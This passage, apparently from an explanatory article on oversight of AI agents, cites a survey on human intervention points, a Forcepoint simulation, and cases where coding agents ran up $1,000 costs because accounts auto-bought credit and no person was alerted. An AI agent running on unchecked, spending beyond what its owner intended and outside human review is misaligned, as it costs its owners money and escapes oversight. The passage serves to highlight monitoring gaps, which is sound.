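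The report also has to reach someone responsible for it. In Cognizant's survey, 46% of organisations had defined the point at which a person steps in for most of their workflows. Jyotika Singh, the Forcepoint researcher behind the simulation, wrote on the company's blog that security teams rarely watch cloud bills and finance teams rarely look at how agents work, so neither may notice a runaway agent.

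Automatic payments can remove the handover to a person altogether. Mint's *This CEO's AI agent burned $1,000 while he was having dinner* describes the case of Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio. Many Maxio employees need approval to exceed their spending limits, but Jenkins had no limit, and the account automatically bought credit $1,000 at a time. He learned from a phone at dinner that a weekend of coding with an agent had cost that much. Albergotti's account also bought credit automatically. Running out of money was the only thing that would have stopped the agent and brought in its owner, but each time it happened, the account bought more credit and the loop continued.
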